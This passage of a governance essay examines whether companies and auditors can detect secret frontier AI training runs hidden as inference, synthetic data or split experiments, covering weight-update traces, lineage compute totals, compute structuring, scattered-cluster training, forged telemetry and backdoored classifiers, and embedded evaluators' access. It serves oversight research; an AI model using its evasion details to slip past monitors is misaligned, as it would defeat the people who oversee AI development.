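*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the interval of a few minutes and adds that updates are becoming less frequent as rollouts get longer. At one update every five minutes, a machine generating rollouts would receive more than 8,000 sets of weights in 29 days. A synthetic data job might need one set for the whole period, and a service for customers perhaps one a week.

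Beam's weights take up about 1 TB in 16-bit form. Reflection used 64 chips in each rack, so its 8,576 generating chips would have filled 134 racks. If each rack held one copy of the model, each weight update would deliver about 134 TB. The generating machines pass the weights to one another, which reduces the load on the trainer, so switch records would show a chain of large transfers that started at the trainer and reached the whole fleet.

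Updates could be much smaller if the run used LoRA, but fingerprints that covered the added weights would still reveal them. Scher and Thiergart, writing about outside inspectors, list repeated changes to weights in memory as a possible sign of training, and estimate that a method for monitoring them could be ready in less than three years. A company that controls its own serving software could simply log each time a machine installs new weights and where those weights came from.

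The rollouts themselves are harder to notice. If Beam's 100 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens each, the text would total about 4 TB. Over four weeks, that is less than 2 MB per second for the entire system, which is tiny compared with the traffic of a large inference service. The real figure would be higher because Reflection's rollouts also carried records that the trainer needed, such as which experts the model had used for each token.

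The volume can also depend on the training method. After the main campaign, Reflection combined two specialised versions of Beam into one. The combined model wrote 4,096 rollouts per step, and the specialised models acted as teachers by indicating which tokens they would have been more likely to produce. The teachers' work was also all inference, but their machines sent the trainer a long list of internal values for every token, which takes far more bandwidth than sending the token itself.

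The two flows together are better evidence than either alone. Text from a data job may sit in storage for weeks before anyone trains on it. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts go to a particular trainer, which soon sends new weights back to the same machines. A checker who found this loop among machines recorded as generating synthetic data would have good reason to think the record was wrong.

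The distinction is less sharp when developers work in rounds. They may generate text with one version of a model, train on the best of it and use the improved version to generate more. If the rounds are days or weeks apart, each looks like a data job followed by a separate training job. The checker would then need the histories of the models and datasets, because a day of network records might show no sign of the training or the new weights.

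Re-running a sample of the output would also help. If the record named a fixed model, re-runs on that model would stop matching the output exactly soon after the first update to the weights. A test that tolerated small differences might miss the first few updates, because each changes the model only slightly, but it should become more reliable as the changes build up.

Honestly declared reinforcement learning is much harder to re-run. When the weights change mid-answer, Beam's system continues with a KV cache that an earlier version computed. To reproduce the answer exactly, a checker would need every version involved and the precise moment of each change. Reflection saved a full 14.5 TB checkpoint every two training steps, so it may not have kept every version, and its recovery system doesn't try to reproduce earlier rollouts exactly. To audit declared reinforcement learning this way, a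 company would have to keep more detailed records than its engineers otherwise need.

Traces also appear on machines that do neither the generating nor the training. Reflection ran its sandboxes on more than 20 clusters across two cloud providers, partly because the company was creating them faster than a single cluster's control software could handle. The system already routes requests differently for training, evaluation and other purposes, and it logs each sandbox's permitted network connections. Evaluations and data jobs use the same service, so sandbox use alone doesn't prove that a model is in training. But the company can use it to count tasks and compare that count with the jobs on record.

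Failures could also reveal links between machines that the records listed as separate jobs. If one of Beam's generating machines failed, the system could usually repair it without disturbing the trainer. If the trainer failed, the whole job had to return to a checkpoint, and the generating machines had to load the restored model before continuing. Independent data jobs don't need to restart whenever a group of research machines breaks down.

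### Can the distinction still support oversight?

Many proposals for limiting AI development assume that inspectors can permit inference while restricting training. Reinforcement learning has made some researchers doubt that this approach will keep working.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective against reinforcement learning. Most of them limit communication between servers, which seriously hinders pretraining. Reinforcement learning can tolerate such limits much better, because a large part of it is inference and the updates can run on a few machines elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built one such prototype, acknowledge that it may not work for reinforcement learning.

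Ansari thinks the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and because fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. Classifiers rely on training and inference producing different physical signs, and those differences may shrink as the methods converge. Ansari also finds no comprehensive framework for governing computing used after training.

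Giving a known model more time to think may require new safety rules, but it does not amount to secretly training another model. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a hidden run, and the evidence for this is strong. Beam and Olmo 3 show that most of the machines in a real training campaign can be running only inference.

The opposing view is that inspectors can manage without a physical distinction if they check the declared work closely enough. The same essay that criticises the prototypes proposes three stricter measures, any one of which it expects would make training impractical with current methods:

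- proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computing or memory
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data

The 95% threshold comes from an estimate of how much computing a country could hide from inspectors. If about 5% is already in secret data centres, a developer gains little from secretly using another 5% of the declared servers. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures, unless AI was already greatly speeding up research. It originally left open whether anyone could introduce the measures quickly. A later note is more optimistic and describes memory proofs and re-running as probably workable.

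These targets are demanding. According to the essay, prototypes for re-running outputs still leave about 1% of traffic unexplained, a hundred times the proposed limit. Exact re-runs could close much of that gap, and Cankaya and colleagues' network recorder would supply the evidence for them. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to decide which work should be allowed, so the recorder doesn't depend on a fixed definition of training. The 95% target is also stricter than it sounds, because published serving speeds vary by far more than 5%.

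An AI company would have to adapt these measures because it runs reinforcement learning legitimately. Wiping memory every few minutes would disrupt its own projects. A rule that all inference must use a fixed, approved model would not work either, since the model in a declared reinforcement learning run changes constantly.

The rule about declared training histories is easier to adapt. The company could register each trainer and record which generating machines it may update, instead of approving thousands of versions one by one. Software on those machines could refuse weights from any other source. An inference job that kept receiving weights from an unregistered trainer would then break the rule, even if all its chips were doing only inference. The company would still have to check that each registered trainer was working on the project it was registered for, and that nobody had altered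 the software that enforced the rule.

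## A large run split into many small experiments

Research experiments are the most natural place to hide a training run, because they are training too. A test for training would only confirm the record, and there is no customer or stored text to compare with the chip-hours. But most experiments are much smaller than a frontier run, so a run recorded as experiments would have to look like many separate jobs. The checker has to find out which jobs belong together.

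### How much computing goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D computing costs at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models the companies never released. All three estimates have wide margins of error.

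Companies differ more in how they divide computing between R&D and serving:

| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
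| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI, which bases Anthropic's on press reports. The second row comes from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. That row is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split for that year. The two sources probably define computing costs differently. The accounts show $17.2 billion in total payments to Microsoft, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for all of OpenAI's cloud computing spending.

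On any of these figures, a hidden run could be a small part of the research budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $140 million, would have been about 3% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on R&D computing other than final runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have been about 31%, which is much harder to overlook. An increase in research spending would not look unusual. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI expected its spending on R&D computing to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

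Denain and Wu point out that these are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail, wait for one another and need debugging, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy. Weeks of steady, high utilisation in jobs recorded as experiments would be a reason to look more closely, although some experiments also use chips efficiently.

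### Splitting in time and in parallel

A developer can split a training run into consecutive jobs. Each job trains for a while and saves a checkpoint, which the next job loads to continue training. The final model is the same as if the run had never stopped. Each job after the first has to read weights that an earlier job wrote, and that link should appear in the storage logs.

Runs that no one is trying to hide also break up this way. Meta had 419 hardware failures while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, gave each restart a new job number, the records would show that one run as more than 400 jobs.

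Splitting a run into consecutive jobs makes each job shorter but doesn't reduce the number of chips needed at once. A 10^26 FLOP run that finishes in 29 days needs 100,000 chips every day. Cutting it into day-long jobs would produce 29 jobs of 100,000 chips each, which are too large to pass for ordinary experiments. If each job used only 1,000 chips and the jobs ran one after another, the run would take about eight years.

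A run made of small jobs therefore also has to be split in parallel, with many jobs training copies of the same model at once. With 1,000 chips per job, about 100 jobs would run at any time, and the whole run would take about 2,900 day-long jobs of 3.5×10^22 FLOP each. The copies have to combine what they have learned, or the run produces 100 weaker models instead of one strong one. Low-communication training makes these exchanges rare, but data still has to pass repeatedly between jobs recorded as unrelated.

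### Compute structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study the same problem among customers of cloud companies. Their term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking a large payment into pieces too small for the bank to report. Their developer rents chips and wants to avoid rules that apply above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. They describe three forms:

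- **Sequential workloads:** each job continues from the previous job's weights, possibly under another account or at another provider.
- **Disaggregated workloads:** jobs under several accounts or at several providers train in parallel and share updates.
- **Masking:** the developer makes training resemble inference or non-AI work.

They consider the sequential form the most straightforward and affordable, because the training itself hardly changes.

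The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that these companies know who their customers are. It assumes they can record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and traffic between nodes and to the outside, though not its code or data. It also assumes they report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which they so far do only partly. Finally, it assumes that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months, because a later one would be out of date.

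The method begins with the provider sorting jobs by whether they are training. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between nodes with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two counts as potentially training, and a job below all three counts as not training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for total operations, a hundredth of the legal limit, because many small pieces can add up to a large run.

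The next step is to look for jobs that might belong together. For every period between the start of a customer's first job and the end of the last, the method adds up the computation in suspected training jobs that followed one another, in jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and in combinations of the two. It marks the customer for inspection if a total exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined operations per second exceed a rate that would train a frontier model in three to four years.

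Completing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes only about 10^18 operations per second, or about 2,600 chips at the speed assumed for the 29-day run. To stay below the limit, a developer would have to accept a model that was years out of date.

Seferis and Fist argue that this method detects all three forms. Splitting a run over time doesn't change its total computing or its average rate. Masking can add activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Parallel jobs must exchange updates, and even if this traffic were cut a thousandfold, a large amount of data would still move at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training that inspectors could investigate every alarm.

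Seferis and Fist support these claims only with arguments. They did not run the method on real or simulated job records, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also expect the thresholds to need regular revision, since the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. They acknowledge an exception for training in which the pieces hardly communicate. For example, a developer might train a model's experts separately and combine them at the end, although nobody has shown that this works at frontier scale.

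The sequential test has another weakness when a company uses it on itself. It adds up all of a customer's suspected training without checking whether one job used another's weights. That works for a customer with little reason to train anything, but an AI company uses far more than 2,600 chips for legitimate training, so the test would flag it for inspection immediately and every day after that.

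### Training on scattered clusters

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the limits of the parallel form in a scenario where a treaty requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer has two years to train on many unregistered clusters below that size, connected by ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet lines.

Rahman's model starts from the operations the machines perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor *η*, which is itself a product:

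*η* = *s* × *c* × *r* × *a*

- *s* is the loss from exchanging updates rarely. It equals 1 − *α* log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion weights, *α* is about 0.05, so 50 steps give 0.91.
- *c* is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman uses 0.99 for 150-fold compression.
- *r* is the loss from averaging many copies that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is usually the largest loss.
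- *a* is the loss from compressing activations when one copy of the model spans several clusters. Otherwise it is 1.

Another factor, *χ*, reflects the model's size. A small cluster lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. Multiplying by both factors gives the size of an ordinary, well-planned run that would produce an equally good model.

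| Computing after *η* (FLOP) | Clusters | *η* | *χ* | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3×10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

*η* is higher in the last row because the cheapest arrangement changes to one that spreads each copy of the model over two clusters. The machines still perform about 12 times as many operations as an ordinary run would need for the same quality. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could pass every existing or proposed threshold, though doing so makes no economic sense today.

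The largest figures are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. The two-year limit also assumes that the treaty has slowed the whole field. At present rates of progress, the same formula gives a limit of about 4.5 months, and finishing in that time would require more than five times as many machines.

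Kryś and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 review. They reported that models of around 10 billion weights trained across continents scored below others of their size. According to Rahman, Kryś and colleagues described the risks for oversight but did not assess whether frontier training on small clusters was feasible. Covenant-72B has since matched Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, with substantially less training text. That weakens the case that such training always produces inferior models, but it doesn't show what would happen at a hundred times the scale.

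Most of the losses in Rahman's model would shrink inside an AI company. Jobs of 1,000 chips could hold much larger models than clusters of 16, and company networks are far faster than a home internet connection. Raising the connection speed from 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second cuts Rahman's hardware cost for 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $13 million. Drift between 100 copies would still waste some compute, but inefficiency alone seems unlikely to stop anyone from splitting a run this way.

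Detection, however, would be easier for a company checking its own chips. Rahman thinks inspectors are unlikely to find scattered clusters by watching internet traffic, because each cluster needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American home's download speed. Rahman's highest-rated countermeasures include a registry of chips and their locations. A company already has a list of the chips it uses, and it doesn't have to search the internet for links between them.

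### What changes inside one company

Several of Seferis and Fist's assumptions are easier to meet when one company schedules all its own jobs. Such a company doesn't need a law or a treaty to combine records from different providers. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from several cloud companies, but its own software decides which work runs where, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic built it to save money and depend less on any one supplier, but such software could also keep a single record of every job.

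A company can also inspect each job's code, training settings and data, and the checkpoint it loads, which a cloud provider can't. If all jobs use the same storage system, its logs can show which job wrote a set of weights and which jobs later read it. A company that uses several clouds would have to combine their logs and record copies made between them. Moving a 15 TB checkpoint should be easy to notice.

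Other parts of the method become less useful. Sorting jobs into training and non-training doesn't help when every experiment is training. Seferis and Fist also treat any data leaving a training job as suspicious, but jobs inside a company constantly share datasets and checkpoints. The company also has to add up computing by model instead of by customer.

### A sweep and a disguised run

A sweep is a set of experiments that compares different ways of training a model. Researchers vary one or more settings, stop the attempts that go badly and repeat the promising ones at larger sizes. They want to learn which settings work, so they may never use most of the resulting models. In a disguised run, by contrast, every job helps improve the same model.

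| | Genuine sweep | Disguised run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New, or the same base model | The result of an earlier job |
| Settings | Vary between jobs | Steady, or follow one schedule |
| Model size | Often varies by orders of magnitude | The same throughout |
| Training data | Often the same, for a fair comparison | Continues to new text |
| Early stops | Common | Rare, except after failures |
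| Afterwards | Researchers compare the results | Another job continues from the weights |

No single row proves much. Researchers sometimes repeat an experiment with identical settings to measure random variation, and the people behind a hidden run could surround it with real experiments. They could also vary settings that make little difference. But changing settings that do matter risks harming the model, and they can't stop passing weights from one supposed experiment to the next without giving up the run.

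Suppose a research team trains 1,500 models with 10^20 FLOP each, 400 with 10^21, 80 with 10^22, 15 with 10^23 and two with 10^24. That is about 2,000 jobs and 5×10^24 FLOP in total. If the team trains every model from scratch, no single model's training totals more than 10^24 FLOP.

The disguised run has about 2,900 jobs of 3.5×10^22 FLOP each. In a list of jobs sorted from largest to smallest, all of them would appear below the sweep's largest experiments.

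### Adding up computing by lineage

A model's lineage consists of all the jobs that contributed to its weights. To find it, a checker starts with the job that saved the model and traces back to the jobs that produced its starting weights. The checker also includes any jobs that exchanged updates with those already on the list, and repeats the search until it finds no more. The computing behind model *m* is then:

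*L*(*m*) = the sum of *C*(*j*) over every job *j* in *A*(*m*)

*C*(*j*) is the compute that job *j* used, and *A*(*m*) is the set of jobs in the lineage. Each job counts once, even if its weights reached the model by several routes.

| How the checker adds up computing | Largest total in the sweep | Largest total in the disguised run |
|---|---|---|
| By job | 10^24 FLOP | 3.5×10^22 FLOP |
| By inherited checkpoints | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
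| By inherited checkpoints and exchanges | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The middle row shows why storage logs alone may not be enough. From them, a checker could find 100 chains of 29 jobs each, with 10^24 FLOP per chain, no more than the sweep's largest experiments. The checker can tell that the chains are training the same model only from the exchanges. Once the checker includes the exchanges, the total grows by about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 on the third day, when about nine-tenths of the run remains.

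Nobody appears to have tested this on a company's records, and the result depends on finding the links between jobs. Jiang and colleagues' tool used network records to find exchanges within known training jobs. Such records can also reveal exchanges between jobs, but if the exchanges are rare, the records would need to cover more than the one minute used there. Saved weights can reveal links too. In the simplest form of low-communication training, all the copies have the same weights just after an exchange, so if supposedly unrelated experiments ever held identical trained weights, they would almost certainly be connected.

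A checker can also test whether a job started from new weights. An untrained model assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its average error (cross-entropy loss, in nats) is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A job whose error starts at 2 or 3 started from trained weights, even if its record lists new ones. The people running the job could falsify its log, so the checker would have to measure the error independently on weights captured at the start.

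Separately trained experts remain a difficult case. If 100 jobs each used 10^24 FLOP to train part of a model and never exchanged updates, their lineages would stay separate until someone combined the parts. The combined model's total would then jump to 10^26 FLOP, after nearly all the computing was done. The company might still find the model before anyone used it, but it could not stop the training early.

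A new model can also learn from an older model's outputs without reusing any of its weights. Tracing the source of the training text, as a company might do for synthetic data, would reveal that connection. But counting all of the older model's compute would overstate what the new model gained, because a dataset may pass on only some of the older model's abilities.

### Honest projects with long lineages

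Many legitimate experiments start from an existing model, so their total computing includes everything used to make that model. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4o at between 10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, and assumes that the reasoning models OpenAI built on it and its smaller version added between 1% and 30%. If an alarm set at 10^25 FLOP counted this earlier training, even an hour-long experiment on GPT-4o would trigger it.

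The simplest solution is to restart the count at every model in the company's register, so that an experiment based on a registered model counts only the computing added since. The register has to name the exact checkpoint, or someone could hide months of extra training under a well-known model's name. It should also state how much computing the project may use, so that a lineage exceeding that total triggers an alarm even if the project is genuine.

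Some legitimate projects would still trigger alarms. A team might keep extending one research model for a year, or restart an abandoned run after fixing a fault. It might also update a customer-facing model with reinforcement learning every week. A large model the company never releases would look much like a hidden one. In each case, someone has to check whether the right people know about the project, and then register it or stop it.

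The number of such alarms is at least limited. Suppose a company has a million chips, uses half of them for R&D and gives a tenth of those to final runs. The other 450,000 R&D chips could perform at most about 4.5×10^26 FLOP in 29 days at the speed assumed for the hidden run. At most 45 lineages with no jobs in common could each add 10^25 FLOP in that time, and experiments' lower utilisation would reduce the number further. A small team could investigate that many by hand.

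## Who inside a company can see and trust the signals

All of these checks work only if someone outside the hidden project can read the company's records and the project's members can't alter them. The more senior the people keeping the secret, the harder it is to meet both conditions.

### Who produces each signal

Job labels are the easiest signal to falsify. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* explains how labels work in Run:ai, software that shares a cluster's chips among jobs. Run:ai categorizes each job as build, train or deploy based on the type of job submitted, without measuring what the chips are doing. Administrators can change which category a type belongs to. If one moved all distributed training into another category, legitimate training jobs would move too, and the dashboard would show a sudden drop in training. A user who submitted a single job under the wrong type wouldn't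 cause such a drop.

The other signals come from equipment or software that a job's owner doesn't normally control. Companies don't publish who holds which permissions, so the last column below is a judgement about a typical arrangement.

| Signal | What produces it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Job label | The job's owner, or a default setting | The owner or an administrator |
| Scheduler log | The software that assigns jobs to chips | Scheduler administrators |
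| Chip telemetry | The chip, through software on its server | Anyone who controls the server's operating system |
| Switch counters | Network switches | Network administrators |
| Storage records | The storage system | Storage administrators |
| Outside meters | Power meters and current probes | Whoever installs them or keeps their readings |

Falsifying one signal is rarely enough to hide a training run. If someone changed the scheduler log to show 1,000 busy chips as idle, the chips' power draw and network traffic would not match the log. Rahman and Tajdari argue that when the chip, the cluster and the whole facility are all monitored, an evader must defeat every layer at once, and the burden adds up. That protection is much weaker if one team administers the scheduler, the switches and the storage, because that team can alter all three sets of records to match.

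### A research team acting alone

Researchers training an unauthorised model might tell the infrastructure team, which runs the clusters, that they are generating synthetic data. They would resemble the "cloud tenant" in Rahman and Tajdari's study, who rents chips and controls the software in their own jobs but not the server's operating system or the hardware.

The researchers can falsify the job's label, its own logs and their account of its purpose, but not the switch counters, the storage records or the scheduler's list of the chips they received. Most of the checks on pretraining still work, and the infrastructure team could fingerprint the weights or run a telemetry classifier without asking the researchers. But if the company gives researchers administrator rights on their servers, the researchers could forge the telemetry too, and the infrastructure team would have to rely on the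 network, storage and outside meters.

The infrastructure team's main weakness is that it may not know which projects the company has approved, so the researchers could pass the hidden run off as an approved experiment. To catch that, the team needs compute totals for each model lineage and a register of approved projects, with entries from whoever approves the computing budget.

A good time to make those entries is when the company commits the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how a developer learns more about a coming run as it approaches. Infrastructure planning starts 3 to 12 months ahead, scaling experiments come 2 to 6 weeks ahead, and the developer commits its chips in the last two weeks. The study recommends notifying regulators at that point, when estimates of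 the run's size are reliable but the developer hasn't yet used most of the computing. Inside a company, the infrastructure team has to hand over the chips then anyway. Researchers could hardly get 100,000 of them without approval for some purpose, so a checker can compare that purpose with what the chips later run.

### When the infrastructure team takes part

If the infrastructure team is also keeping the run secret, it has the same powers as Rahman and Tajdari's second kind of evader, the "hardware operator", who controls all the software and can reschedule work. Rahman and Tajdari describe a company hiding training from a regulator, but an infrastructure team could use these powers against colleagues in finance, security or internal audit. They expect disguises designed for one kind of evader to work reasonably well for the other. The operator's extra advantage is being able to forge the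 readings.

The infrastructure team could alter any record it administers, and it could also weaken the detectors. It might allow training activity into the reference recordings, which can make a detector miss training without causing extra alarms. It could also raise the probability threshold at which a classifier reports training. Rahman and Tajdari note that a compute provider would probably prefer a high threshold anyway, to avoid flagging legitimate work, so the change would have an innocent explanation.

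The checks that still work use records from other departments or other companies, such as electricity bills. If 100,000 chips each drew a kilowatt, they would use about 70,000 megawatt-hours in 29 days, far too much for chips recorded as idle or awaiting repair. The bill would not help if the team had recorded the chips as busy with other work.

A false record of customer serving is easier to expose, because the billing and product teams have their own counts of what customers used. Auditors could compare those counts with the chip-hours in the ledger, using purchase records instead of the infrastructure team's inventory for the number of chips. To check synthetic data work, they could ask for the generated text and re-run a sample on machines they control, if they had received hashes of the records during the work. Research experiments are again the hardest to check. Code and checkpoints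 might expose a false entry, but auditors would have to get them from the team under suspicion.

When a company rents its chips, its own infrastructure staff can't alter the cloud provider's records. According to Erben and colleagues, cloud providers already collect, for billing and performance monitoring, much of the data needed to estimate the type and size of a customer's work. They add that this data is less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are closely integrated or part of the same company, as at Google.

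An audit team could also install its own meters on racks or power cables and send the readings directly to its own machines. It would have to deal with the power-smoothing equipment inside the racks, and someone would have to stop the infrastructure team from moving the meters or the chips. The memory test that Monfared and colleagues designed doesn't require trusting the server or the chip, but it can't distinguish training from inference.

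### Making chip telemetry trustworthy

Outside meters take work to install, while every chip already reports on itself. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for trusting those reports when the hardware operator may be the evader:

- The monitoring program reads the values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware. Otherwise, software on the server can return forged values.
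- The chip's hardware signs the readings with a secret key, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the checker. The signed message also includes a fresh random number, which stops the operator from sending old readings from permitted work.
- The checker can verify that the monitoring software is the approved version. An altered version could label everything as inference.

Parts of this technology exist. Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two. Platform attestation lets an outsider verify that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing lets an outsider verify which code is running in a protected area of the chip, which could help to meet the condition on monitoring software. Aarne calls the existing technology a patchwork, without the standards that a rule or agreement would need. To cover a whole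 data centre, it would also need physical protection, such as tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access.

The condition on protected reading looks furthest from being met. Proving that a chip is genuine doesn't prove that a program on the server has passed on the chip's power and memory readings unchanged. Rahman and Tajdari leave this as an open problem in hardware security. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a complete on-chip logging system was not yet available. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss.

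A company can catch a research team acting alone without special chips that sign their readings, because an honest infrastructure team controls the operating system that reads the telemetry. It would need those chips if the infrastructure team were also under suspicion. Signed readings only cover the chips that send them, so an auditor would still need an independent count of the company's chips.

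### When senior leaders take part

Senior leaders might be able to hide a training run without falsifying anything. They could approve the run, record it accurately in a restricted register and tell the staff involved that it is confidential. An infrastructure team that checked the register would find an authorised project, but the board and outside evaluators would not know about it because nobody had shown them the entry.

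Honest organisations restrict sensitive projects in much the same way. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. An unexplained code name in a scheduler log is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing.

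Leaders also choose the monitoring tools and decide who receives the alarms. Executives could order their own company's classifier replaced with one containing a backdoor, whereas in Rahman and Tajdari's absolute worst case, a developer has to infiltrate the regulator to make that replacement.

The remaining signals are held by people the leaders can't instruct, such as a cloud provider or an auditor who reports to the board. With direct access to the switch and storage logs, the auditor could trace lineages and compare the totals with the list of projects the board has seen. The auditor would need to start collecting records, or at least their hashes, before the run began, because copies requested afterwards would come from staff who answer to the executives.

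Employees are another source of evidence. A run on 100,000 chips needs people to keep the network, storage and power working, and some of them might notice that a project's description doesn't match its size. But leaders could divide the work so that few people knew enough to be suspicious, and those who did might believe that the board had approved the run.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have recently gained much more access to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six team members company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*,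 adds that the team's internal tools are roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

It is unclear from these accounts whether METR can read cluster records such as scheduler logs, switch counters and storage records. That may depend on whether Anthropic's own risk staff can read them. Freedom to talk to employees could matter as much, because a passing remark about a chip shortage might lead an evaluator to ask where the chips had gone.

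Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In the case of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If METR found an undeclared run, it could probably publish that conclusion, but readers might have to take much of it on trust.

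OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
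|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the inner workings of models | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in its first assessment | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
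| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

OpenAI's list of resources for assessors includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Neither that list nor Transluce's description of its access includes cluster records, though OpenAI doesn't state that they are off limits. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or decline. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. An assessor with similar terms could therefore ask for cluster records, and a refusal would become public.

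A more serious limit is that these assessors study models and runs that OpenAI has shown them. METR can examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in detail, but without cluster records it has to take OpenAI's word that the run is the largest. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

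Under its terms, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. Under such terms, an evaluator who found signs of an undeclared run could tell directors without relying on executives to pass the message on.

### A regulator's view

Regulators have even less access than embedded evaluators. Erben and colleagues examined how the European Union could enforce its 10^25 FLOP threshold against developers who understate a run or don't declare it. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

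To check a declared training run, a regulator could compare an estimate based on hardware use with one based on the model's size and training data. The two can differ by up to a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. They acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures and can make them agree.

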